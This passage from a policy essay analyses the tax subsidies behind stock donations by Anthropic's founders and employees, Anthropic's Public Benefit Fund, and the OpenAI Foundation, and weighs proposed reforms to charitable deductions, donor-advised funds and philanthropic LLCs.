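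Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave before the listing. KQED reports that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but they haven't named the nonprofit. Their deduction was probably very small if the nonprofit was a private foundation, but could be much larger, within the income limits, if it was a public charity.

Those income limits also restrict the founders' deductions. Suppose the average founder paid nothing for their shares, gives $16 billion of them to a donor-advised fund, and sells the other $4 billion. The sale produces $4 billion of income, so the founder can deduct 30 percent of that, or $1.2 billion. Because the income is a long-term capital gain, each dollar deducted saves only about 19 cents. The deduction is therefore worth about $227 million, or 1.4 percent of the gift. If the gift went to a private foundation instead, the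 limit would be 20 percent and the deduction would be worth about $151 million.

The founder could spread the sales over the year of the gift and the next five years, but the total deduction would stay about the same. Only a large income from some other source would change it much. To deduct the whole $16 billion over six years, the founder would need an income of about $8.9 billion a year.

The next table applies these assumptions to all seven founders and adds the taxes on capital gains and estates.

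| What the founders would otherwise have done | Subsidy rate | Public cost of the $112 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the shares and spent the money | 25% | $28 billion |
| Sold the shares and left the money to heirs | 55% | $62 billion |
| Held the shares until death and left them to heirs | 41% | $46 billion |
| Held the shares until death and left them to charity | 1.4% | $1.6 billion |

Some evidence supports the last row. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's final prospectus, the founders made their promise when they set up the company, long before the shares were worth billions. If they would have kept it eventually anyway, giving sooner costs the treasury little. But the promise isn't binding, and the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."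 For someone who expects most such promises to lapse, one of the higher rows fits better.

The small deduction also gives Congress less leverage over these donors, because they would lose little by giving it up. If the founder in the example gave the $16 billion to a 501(c)(4) organization, they would lose the $227 million deduction but still avoid $3.8 billion in capital gains tax. They would keep about 94 percent of the tax relief and escape most of the limits on lobbying that come with the charitable deduction.

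The founders can also give away their shares without giving up their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. A company owned by the founders holds this share, and Sataua notes that a founder can stay in that company after giving away 98 percent of their ordinary shares. A separate trust limits the founders' control by electing most of the directors. Critics of concentrated power can object to this arrangement, but it does not increase the tax subsidy.

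### Employees' shares and the company match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches the shares they pledge to charity three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch, whose estimates Canelakes cites, put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. The match therefore averages a little over two to one.

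The company's match lowers the public's share of the total gift. Suppose an early employee gives a donor-advised fund $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing, and would otherwise have sold them and spent the money. If the employee has enough income taxed at the top rate, the tax relief is $588,000, as in Example A. But the company adds $3 million, so the relief is about 15 percent of the $4 million that reaches the fund.

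The company may also get a deduction for its $3 million, within limits based on its income. At the corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction would save it at most about $567,000 in a single year, which would raise the public's share to 29 percent. If the company had no taxable income, it would save nothing that year.

Newer employees who receive shares as pay usually owe income tax on the shares' value when they receive them, so they have little untaxed gain if they give the shares away soon afterward. On a $1 million gift, such an employee might save $350,000 through the deduction and nothing in capital gains tax. If the company matches the gift one-to-one, the saving is 17.5 percent of the $2 million total, not counting any deduction the company takes.

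Employees are more likely than founders to be able to use their whole deduction, because pay in shares counts as income. Someone who receives $5 million of shares in a year can deduct up to $1.5 million of donated stock that year. The charitable deduction is therefore a larger part of the subsidy for employees than for billionaire founders.

Anthropic's investors pay for the match, because each new share slightly dilutes the existing ones. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the match as a non-cash expense for the company and a cost to shareholders. 日本時事新聞 reports that the expense was $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of operating costs. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and another 28 million after September. Together these are about a tenth of the shares implied by TechCrunch's $53 billion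 estimate, so most of the match may still be to come.

Disclosure rules meant for investors therefore let outsiders see roughly how much the company is contributing, but much less about where the money goes. Anthropic works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. If an AI safety group that checks Anthropic's claims received $5 million from such a fund, the public record wouldn't show whether Anthropic employees had recommended the grant.

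The money could also sit in these funds for years after employees have taken their deductions. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects AI workers to give quickly, but his company benefits when people open accounts. The funds' payouts after spring 2027, when many employees will first be able to sell or donate most of their shares, will be better evidence than his prediction.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

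On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. The company said it chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving." It also promised that none of the Anthropic shares in the fund would go toward lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

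Stockholders appear to have approved the plan. Under the terms Anthropic had announced, it could contribute the shares only with their approval, and its final prospectus, filed on November 19, states that it has already contributed 846.8 million. Press accounts of the prospectus don't report a vote. Any approval came from the pre-listing stockholders, so members of the public who bought shares on the Nasdaq had no part in the decision.

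Each time Anthropic's share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, the board may add up to another 2 percent of the company to the fund, though it doesn't have to. The first milestone is $124.50. To prevent a brief spike from counting, the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average over the final ten days before the contribution must also be above the milestone.

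Tax law normally treats a company and its wholly owned LLC as one taxpayer, so Anthropic got no deduction when it put shares into the fund. It can get one when the fund gives shares or cash to a qualifying charity. Payments made directly to displaced workers wouldn't count as charitable gifts, though some might qualify as business expenses.

Since January 2026, a company has been able to deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that falls between 1 and 10 percent of its taxable income. It can carry gifts above the 10 percent limit forward for five years. The table shows the first-year effect if the fund gives $1 billion of shares to public charities and the company makes no other gifts.

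| Anthropic's taxable income that year | Deduction | Tax saved | Share of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 billion | $180 million | $37.8 million | 3.8% |
| $10 billion | $900 million | $189 million | 18.9% |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $105 million | 10.5% |

The rate peaks when the gift is a tenth of the company's income. At higher incomes, the 1 percent floor removes more of the deduction. Anthropic may be in the first row for now. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though accounting losses can differ greatly from tax losses.

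The company also gets no capital gains relief from the gift, because a company never owes tax when it sells its own shares. It could have sold $1 billion of new stock to investors tax-free and donated the cash. A founder who gives away $1 billion of the same stock may avoid $238 million in tax. The company's gift does reduce tax revenue indirectly, because the new shares lower the value of existing ones, and so shrink the gains on which other stockholders will eventually owe tax. That loss is hard to estimate, partly because some stockholders are tax-exempt or live abroad.

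If Anthropic had given the same shares to a private foundation, it could have started claiming deductions immediately, but most of those deductions would probably have expired unused. With taxable income of $10 billion a year, it could have deducted about $5.4 billion of a $70 billion gift over six years. The LLC lets Anthropic give shares gradually and claim deductions for as long as it has enough income.

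A foundation would have benefited the public more than the company. A private foundation with $70 billion would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year and publish its grants. The fund, an LLC, has no minimum payout, and Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that with an LLC "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary." But the LLC doesn't get a foundation's low tax rate on investment income. If it sold $10 billion of shares and earned 5 percent a year on the proceeds, the company could owe $105 million a year in tax, compared with about $7 million for a foundation.

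**Who controls the money.** When EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) appeared on October 21, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund. The final prospectus includes some of this information. Anthropic's board will decide on payments until it approves separate rules for the fund, and managers will then take over. The first four are co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the company's directors.

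Shah also runs a global health charity and is the only one of the four who isn't a founder of the company. None of them represents taxpayers or likely recipients. The company says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months and report on its activities, but it has given no schedule for payments.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the public benefit of the fund may be harder to judge if it pays people outside conventional charities. That is a good reason to want detailed reports, but the tax-subsidy argument is weakest for direct payments. If the fund sends $10,000 each to 100,000 laid-off workers, the company gets no charitable deduction for the $1 billion. If it gives the $1 billion to universities instead, the company may save up to $189 million in tax, and the universities already have to publish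 returns.

The promise about lobbying covers only the fund's shares. Anthropic has separately made two donations in 2026, totaling $40 million, to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) organization that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said both donations were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate.

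The company can't deduct these donations as charity. It might be able to deduct part of the $40 million as a business expense, but not the part that pays for lobbying or for urging the public to support legislation. Deducting the whole amount would save at most $8.4 million. Ordinary business deductions also aren't subsidies under Surrey's baseline, which subtracts the costs of earning income.

Keeping the fund out of politics may make less difference than it seems. Anthropic has committed $200 million of its own to research on AI's effects on work. If the fund later pays for research the company would otherwise have funded, the company has more cash left for advocacy. The promise would still stop a $70 billion pool of stock from financing campaigns directly, which has some value because 501(c)(4) organizations can easily turn donated stock into advocacy.

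### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation began as the nonprofit that set up OpenAI in 2015. It now holds about 26 percent of the company, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that it can appoint the company's board. AFP reported that its stake was worth more than the Gates Foundation's endowment when OpenAI restructured.

Donors' deductions account for almost none of this wealth. Donors gave the nonprofit about $130 million. Even if the treasury had lost 75 cents on every dollar, the highest rate in Example A, the loss would be about $98 million, or less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $130 billion stake. Nearly all of the stake's value comes from the company's later growth.

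The foundation's own tax exemption could be worth far more. An individual who sold a $130 billion stake that had cost almost nothing would owe about $31 billion in tax. A public charity would normally owe nothing, and a private foundation would owe about $1.8 billion. The foundation would save this tax only if it sold, and it may keep much of the stake to retain its influence over the company. A critic could still use the exemption to argue for a payout requirement, but it has no bearing on what any donor owes.

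Charity law gives the public a firmer claim. A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for the purposes in its founding documents. If they don't, there is usually no stockholder who can sue, so state attorneys general can act for the public. They can do this whether or not anyone has taken a tax deduction for a gift to the charity. The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outperform people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

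This power affected OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated the plan for more than a year. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit kept a safety committee that can stop the release of a model, and it kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider the mission and not investors' profits. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes to this arrangement.

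Few donors face this much public oversight, and none of it came from a subsidy. But the attorneys general enforce the foundation's charitable purpose and don't choose its grants. Voters who care more about the cost of living than about AI can't use charity law to make the foundation spend its money on that instead. If anything, its mission gives it a duty to take the risks of AI seriously, regardless of public opinion.

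Charity law also gives some taxpayers more say than others. Voters in Delaware and California elect the attorneys general who oversee the foundation, but a taxpayer in Ohio can't vote for either. Attorneys general have small charity departments and usually intervene only when directors seem to have broken the law, so they are unlikely to act if a foundation spends its money slowly or unwisely but within its purpose.

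One reasonable question is how much the foundation spends. EconoTimes reported that in March 2026 the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1 percent of its $130 billion stake. If the 5 percent payout rule applied to the whole stake, the minimum would be $6.5 billion. But the foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, which has no such minimum. It could reply that selling shares faster would weaken its control over the company, and that this control may matter more to its mission than its grants do.

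The Anthropic fund gives attorneys general much less to enforce, because its shares belong to a company with stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profits against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Charity law protects the fund's money once it goes to a charity, but until then the public can rely on little more than the company's promise.

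### The "double benefit" and Congress

Some members of Congress worried about the prospect of these gifts in 2026, particularly because of the lost tax on the gains, according to UCLA Law. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law there, calls the combination of a full deduction and an untaxed gain a "double benefit."

Suppose a donor has $1 million of shares that cost nothing and enough income to use the whole deduction at 35 percent.

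| | Sell the shares, then give the cash | Give the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax paid | $238,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $762,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $266,700 | $350,000 |
| Net cost to the treasury | $28,700 | $350,000 |

Donating the shares directly gives the charity another $238,000 and costs the treasury another $321,300. The treasury therefore loses $1.35 for each extra dollar the charity receives. Even a supporter of the charitable deduction might think this a poor bargain, and Andrews's baseline doesn't justify it.

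The Anthropic founders would save far more by avoiding capital gains tax than by taking the charitable deduction. In the example above, the income limits reduce the tax savings from deducting the $112 billion pledge to about $1.6 billion. The capital gains tax on the same shares would be about $26.7 billion if the founders sold them instead, so the members of Congress who focus on the untaxed gain are right to do so.

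Congress could tax the gain when a donor gives the shares away, as it already does for gifts to political committees. It could still act before most of the founders' shares can be transferred, so it would be setting rules for future gifts without changing them for past ones. On a $16 billion gift, the average founder would owe about $3.8 billion.

But a founder could avoid the new tax by keeping the shares until death and leaving them to charity, because the gain on inherited shares already goes untaxed. The treasury would then collect nothing, and charities might wait 40 years for the money. To prevent this, Congress would also have to tax gains at death, which would affect many people who never give to charity. The founders could also give less, since they can revoke their pledges.

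### The part that will go to AI safety

None of these donors has published a figure for how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company. Its fund may focus on workers. KQED reports that charities for global health and animal welfare also expect large gifts from employees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said at least one co-founder will give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion covers medical research, jobs and community programs as well as "AI resilience," which overlaps with safety.

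In the best-known forecast, a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving was on track to give to all its causes in 2026. Even a small share might therefore transform the field.

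The same caution applies to the subsidy. If the founders give a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety and would otherwise have sold those shares and spent the money, the public contributes about $2.8 billion to that work through lost tax. The other $25 billion of lost tax would support causes that voters may like much better.

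## Which public claims remain without a subsidy

Suppose a founder sells $100 million of listed shares that cost almost nothing, pays $23.8 million in capital gains tax, and puts the remaining $76.2 million into an LLC that hires AI safety researchers and policy analysts. The founder claims no deduction. A second founder saves up to $44.8 million in tax by giving $76.2 million of the same shares to a private foundation, which pays for a similar team. The two teams publish the same findings, and the same members of Congress read them.

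Premise 4 is true only of the second founder, so the tax-subsidy argument can give the public a say over that founder's team but not over the first founder's. A critic must either accept that result or admit that their real objection is not about tax.

### Accepting the result

Defenders of donors can call this a fair bargain. Congress offers tax relief on certain conditions, and a donor who declines the relief doesn't have to meet them. Brakman Reiser and Dean explain in Inside Philanthropy's *For-Profit Philanthropy Is Eroding the Legal Foundations of Charitable Giving* that legislators knew it would be hard to collect more tax from the richest Americans, so they settled for modest control over their giving. The first founder has paid the tax, and elected officials can spend that $23.8 million as they like. The LLC must still obey laws that apply to everyone, such as those on lobbying and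 campaign finance.

Brakman Reiser worries that philanthropic LLCs increase the influence of the rich, but accepts much of this defense. Brakman Reiser thinks private property is so basic to US law that donors who ask for no tax relief or other public benefit will probably stay free to invest, give and keep their affairs private.

A critic who cares only about fair taxation can accept the result too. Gunther, in *Rob Reich*, quotes Reich's complaint that "the wealthier you are, the cheaper it is for you to be virtuous." The first founder got no discount, so the complaint doesn't apply. Gunther points out that under Reich's reform, the Hollywood executive David Geffen could still give $100 million to put his name on a concert hall, but he wouldn't get a big deduction for it.

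If they accept the result, though, most critics must also accept that the public could have the least say over the donors they worry about most. Brakman Reiser notes that LLCs could split philanthropy in two. The merely wealthy would take the tax relief and follow the rules, while the very rich could afford to do without the relief and avoid them.

### The objection from power

Reich and Saunders-Hastings think the deeper problem is the power that giving confers. Reich calls big philanthropy "an exercise of power" that deserves scrutiny. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), Saunders-Hastings argues that citizens should share control over some matters equally, and that donors can take some of that control even when their gifts do good. This objection applies to both founders alike. But unlike the tax-subsidy argument, it requires a reason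 to think a decision belongs to the public and evidence that the gift gave the donor control over it.

Saunders-Hastings's main example is public schooling, which most people agree is a matter for voters. Other fields are harder to classify. In *Critical Dialogue*, Saunders-Hastings reviews a book by the political theorist Theodore Lechterman, who argues that citizens should decide matters of basic justice together, while donors can properly pay for public goods that justice doesn't require. Saunders-Hastings objects that many fields include both matters of basic justice and these other goods, so anyone applying the rule must first settle deep disagreements about what justice requires.

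AI safety also includes both. Research on detecting deception in AI systems produces knowledge that anyone can use or ignore, and it's hard to see why voters should control who pays for it. But whether a company may release a dangerous system is a matter for the law. If a donor offered to fund a government testing office on condition that it tested only for risks the donor chose, the donor would be buying part of a public decision.

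In *Patriotic Philanthropy?*, Lemos and Charles describe a real case of this kind from Baltimore. In 2016, the Texas billionaires John and Laura Arnold gave $360,000 so that the city's police could try out a surveillance plane, which filmed the city for up to ten hours a day. If the police had used taxpayers' money, a five-member city board would have had to approve the deal. Because the money was private, the police skipped that step, and residents learned of the program only when Bloomberg exposed it that August. The objection hardly depends on whether the Arnolds deducted the gift.

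Most AI safety grants give donors much less control than that, because they pay for research and advocacy that officials are free to reject. Gunther makes a similar point about the Gates Foundation's grants to schools, which give the foundation influence but not power because elected school boards can turn the money down. Thompson, who runs a center for the study of liberty, discusses a similar reply to Reich, that charities can refuse a foundation's grant. Reich answered that they hardly ever do. Thompson agrees, but says this is because charities decide which foundations suit them before they apply. That is less reassuring in a field with only a few large funders, where a group that decides not to apply to one may have no one else to ask.

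In a passage that Philanthropy Daily quotes, Saunders-Hastings says that a donor's influence over policy depends partly on how large the gifts are compared with the whole sector. A few donors supply much of the charitable money for AI safety, so they have a lot of power over the groups that depend on it. They have much less power over AI itself, because companies spend far more on it than donors do. The objection from power is therefore stronger against a funder's influence over AI safety researchers than against its influence over national policy.

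### Why giving and not spending?

*Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, questions whether giving deserves more scrutiny than other uses of money. According to the post, any spending is an exercise of power because the money could have gone elsewhere. Nobody thinks voters should have to approve the purchase of a $10 book, and scrutinizing people more closely when they give the $10 away could discourage generosity.

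One commenter replied that personal spending has a natural limit. Larry Ellison can spend $200 million on a yacht, but a second yacht would add little, whereas a donor can keep doubling their gifts and affect more people each time. Another said that buying things for oneself doesn't shape policy for other people the way some philanthropy does.

These replies work for yachts but not for investments. If the first founder had put the $76.2 million into an AI company instead of AI safety research, the money might have affected just as many strangers, and voters would have had no more say. Critics who object to the founder's power should object to that investment too. Some do, but then their complaint is about wealth and AI in general, and philanthropy is only one example.

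The objection from power also needs a remedy that works when the donor takes no tax break. Saunders-Hastings suggests allowing the charitable deduction only for gifts without restrictions, which would not affect a founder who claims no deduction. Lechterman's more drastic plan would affect gifts by both founders. Every citizen would get vouchers of equal value to give to nonprofits. Rich people could buy more at a price that rose with each purchase, and groups trying to influence public debate could accept only vouchers. In the United States, a ban on cash gifts to such groups would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The plan also wouldn't cover analysts employed directly by the founder's LLC unless Congress extended it to them.

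### Looking for a subsidy anyway

A critic who wants to keep the tax-subsidy argument could look for some other benefit that the first founder received from the state.

The founder paid no tax on the shares' growth until selling them. Suppose a $10 million stake grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years. An owner who pays the 23.8 percent tax once, at the end, keeps about $53.6 million, compared with about $43.4 million if they had paid it on each year's growth. The delay is worth roughly $10 million.

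But any shareholder who waits to sell gets this benefit. Surrey's baseline also leaves out unrealized gains, so a critic who relies on official lists of tax expenditures can't easily call the tax delay a subsidy. Even if the delay is a subsidy, the obvious remedy is to tax everyone's gains each year. The delay is no reason to single out people who spend the money on AI safety.

Estate tax raises the same problem. If the founder would otherwise have left the $76.2 million to heirs, spending it on researchers would save up to $30.5 million in estate tax, but so would spending it on luxuries.

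If the founder gives the money to a nonprofit instead of hiring researchers directly, the nonprofit's own tax exemption may count as a subsidy. *The Tenuous Place of Big Philanthropy in America's Social Contract* (American Affairs, 2023) makes a similar conservative argument about foundations. Governments collect taxes by force, and an exempt foundation benefits from that system, so the essay argues that a foundation that breaks the conditions of its exemption is using the state's power for private benefit.

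The tax exemption is a good reason to enforce the conditions on the nonprofit that has it. But someone who gave the nonprofit $20 benefits from the same exemption, so it can't explain why the public should have a special claim on the founder. The exemption also disappears if the founder's LLC hires the researchers directly.

Even without a subsidy, the founder's fortune depends on the protection of courts, police and company law, which taxpayers fund. Murphy and Nagel's view of ownership supports this point philosophically. But the same institutions protect every house and savings account in the country, so the claim applies to their owners too. A critic could narrow it to owners of LLCs, because state law creates these companies and limits their owners' liability. That would still include many plumbers and restaurants, since the LLC is the most popular form for new American businesses.

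### A claim to the wealth itself

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released on June 18, 2026, would give the public half of the largest US AI companies. The proposal doesn't depend on a tax break or on what rich people do with their money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock.

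A commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

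Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared knowledge to Norway's oil, whose profits go into a national fund. He says that when a public resource produces wealth, the public should share in it. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested public funds of some kind.

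Sanders's plan would affect AI safety donors more than most changes to the charitable deduction would. If the public took half of Anthropic and the company's value stayed the same, the founders' $112 billion pledge would be worth $56 billion. The founders could still give away what remained without asking anyone, because Sanders wants the public to control the companies, not their owners' gifts. His argument also wouldn't cover money from other industries, such as the fortune Jaan Tallinn made from Skype.

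Sanders's argument has weaknesses of its own. Norway owned its oil, and once a company pumps oil out, nobody else can have it, whereas a book is still there after an AI system has learned from it. And if AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, it isn't clear why only Americans should receive the dividend. The writers and programmers whose work the companies used may have the best claim, wherever they live.

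Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

### Would stricter rules push donors toward LLCs?

If Congress made foundations pay out or disclose more, donors might use LLCs instead, and the public would learn less than it does now. This worry is reasonable only if foundation rules are an important reason donors choose LLCs.

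Some donors and advisers say they favor LLCs because they allow more flexibility or face fewer rules. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should you choose a philanthropic LLC for your charity?* recommends LLCs for their flexibility, privacy and control, and because they involve "less regulation and red tape." Inside Philanthropy's *What is an LLC?* lists the lack of a payout rule among the attractions. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and Priscilla Chan chose an LLC for its flexibility. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for becoming an LLC, as did Anthropic for setting up its Public Benefit Fund as one.

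Donors who say they want flexibility often want freedom from a particular rule. Zuckerberg wanted to give away nearly all his Facebook shares while keeping control of the company. As Stanford Social Innovation Review explains, a private foundation generally can't keep more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. It has five years to sell any excess it receives as a gift, or ten with an extension, and then faces a tax of 200 percent. Foundations may also face penalties for investments that are too risky, which can discourage them from backing start-ups.

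The timing suggests that regulation isn't the whole explanation. Laurene Powell Jobs and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up two of the first well-known philanthropic LLCs in 2004, about 35 years after Congress wrote the main rules for foundations. New fortunes in Silicon Valley and the fashion for combining grants with investments probably mattered too. Bridgespan (2024), a consulting group for nonprofits, reported that the most generous donors increasingly use both LLCs and donor-advised funds. But the growth of donor-advised funds is weak evidence about regulation, because they offer a more generous deduction than foundations as well as lighter rules.

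None of this measures how donors react when the rules change. To measure that, researchers would have to count new LLCs and foundations before and after a reform. They can count foundations, but Brakman Reiser and Dean point out that nobody knows how many philanthropic LLCs exist. This secrecy, which worries critics, also makes it hard to study why donors choose it.

Stricter rules would at least have little effect on money already in foundations. The Good Ventures Foundation can't move its $10.1 billion into an LLC that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own, because the money has to stay in charity. The risk is limited to future gifts and depends on the rule. A 7 percent payout requirement shouldn't bother a donor who wants to spend 10 percent on AI safety every year. A ban on funding groups that lobby might well persuade the same donor to use an LLC.

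A higher tax on foundations' investment income would also leave them with an advantage. Under the House's abandoned 2025 plan, a foundation with $432 million of taxable investment income would have paid about $43 million at the top rate of 10 percent. The owner of an LLC could owe $103 million on the same income. The foundation would still be much cheaper for a donor who plans to hold investments for a long time and sell them along the way.

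Congress could also try to keep donors using foundations by loosening the rules. Brakman Reiser thinks this would be counterproductive, since it would increase the influence that the rules are supposed to limit. Congress would also give up information about nearly $2 trillion that foundations already hold, in the hope of attracting an unknown amount of new money.

### Which reform answers which premise

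The main proposals address different parts of the tax-subsidy argument, and most would not affect the founder who sold the shares and paid the tax.

| Reform | What it answers | Effect on the founder who paid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| A capped tax credit in place of the deduction | Premise 1, by reducing the cost to the treasury | None |
| A tax on the gain when donors give shares away | Premise 1, by ending the other main income tax benefit | None |
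| No deduction for gifts to policy groups | Premise 1, for those gifts only | None |
| A deduction only for unrestricted gifts | Premise 3, by limiting donors' control | None |
| A payout rule for donor-advised funds | Premise 3, by making sure the money reaches charities | None |
| Disclosure by large philanthropic LLCs | Premise 3, for gifts their owners deduct | Some, if it also covers spending that nobody deducts |

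Gunther describes Reich's proposal as a tax credit capped at, say, $1,000 a year, so that a billionaire could save no more than a middle-class donor. It would remove nearly all of the $35 million that the deduction saves the donor in Example A. The donor in Example B would lose only $21 million of relief on a $1 billion gift, and would keep $238 million in capital gains relief if they would otherwise have sold the shares. The credit would therefore make the subsidy fairer among ordinary donors but leave most of it in place for some of the richest. Reich made the proposal as a scholar, in *Just Giving*, and it is not a bill.

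**Taxing gains on donated shares** would remove the $238 million. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option for gifts to charity. Senator Whitehouse and Representative Chu's End Tax Breaks for Dark Money Act would tax the gains only on gifts to 501(c)(4) organizations. The bill had not become law when California's wealth tax campaign drew attention to the tax break in 2026.

If Congress adopted both this tax and Reich's credit, large donors would receive almost no income tax relief. The public would recover the revenue, but the case for giving it a say in the grants would be weaker. A critic who wants the public to have both would have to rely on the objection from power.

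**No deduction for policy groups.** David Callahan, who founded Inside Philanthropy, spent 15 years helping to build Demos, a progressive think tank that relies on foundations and large donors. In Inside Philanthropy's *Second Thoughts*, he argues that much giving to such groups is really political spending, and doubts that taxpayers should subsidize it. He admits he has no complete plan for reform. Ending the deduction would affect many AI safety groups that work on policy, but their largest donors could give to 501(c)(4) organizations instead, avoid capital gains tax and remain anonymous.

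**Unrestricted gifts.** Saunders-Hastings wants to reduce donors' power without handing all the money to the government. Under this proposal, a donor could deduct a gift for an AI safety group's general support, but not one that paid only for a project the donor had chosen. The rule would need to deal with private foundations, because a donor can make an unrestricted gift to a foundation, then sit on its board and decide how it spends the money.

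**Payouts from donor-advised funds.** Brakman Reiser and Dean support the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021. It would have kept the immediate deduction for donors whose funds paid out the money within about 15 years. Donors who wanted more time would have received no income tax deduction until the money reached a working charity. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023.

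Of these reforms, this one follows most directly from the subsidy. The donor has already received the tax relief, so the public can reasonably insist that a charity gets the money. The donor would still choose the cause. A similar law could matter a great deal for Anthropic's employees, many of whom may soon put large sums into donor-advised funds. Fifteen years would still be a long time for donors who think the most dangerous period for AI is close.

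**Disclosure by LLCs.** Brakman Reiser doubts that Congress could justify special disclosure rules for philanthropic LLCs unless the rules were tied to a tax benefit. Congress could tie them by requiring LLC owners to publish any gift above, say, $1 million that they deduct. This would reveal grants to charities but not investments, lobbying or the first founder's payroll.

Brakman Reiser and Dean suggest a voluntary arrangement that could cover all of an LLC's spending. The LLC would promise to publish its spending and give a watchdog group a signed form choosing to have the LLC taxed as a corporation. If the LLC broke its promise, the watchdog could file the form. The LLC would then owe 21 percent corporate tax when it sold shares, and its owners would owe tax again when they took the money out. On a $100 million gain, the total tax could rise from $23.8 million to about $39.8 million.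 The threat is serious, but only donors who already favor openness are likely to sign.

A mandatory rule for the first founder would need a different justification, and lobbying law offers one. Congress requires lobbyists to register and report their spending, whether or not they get a tax break, because the public has an interest in knowing who is trying to influence its laws. Congress could use the same reasoning to require LLCs to report large spending on AI policy, but the rule would be hard to defend unless it also covered AI companies and other businesses that spend for the same purpose.
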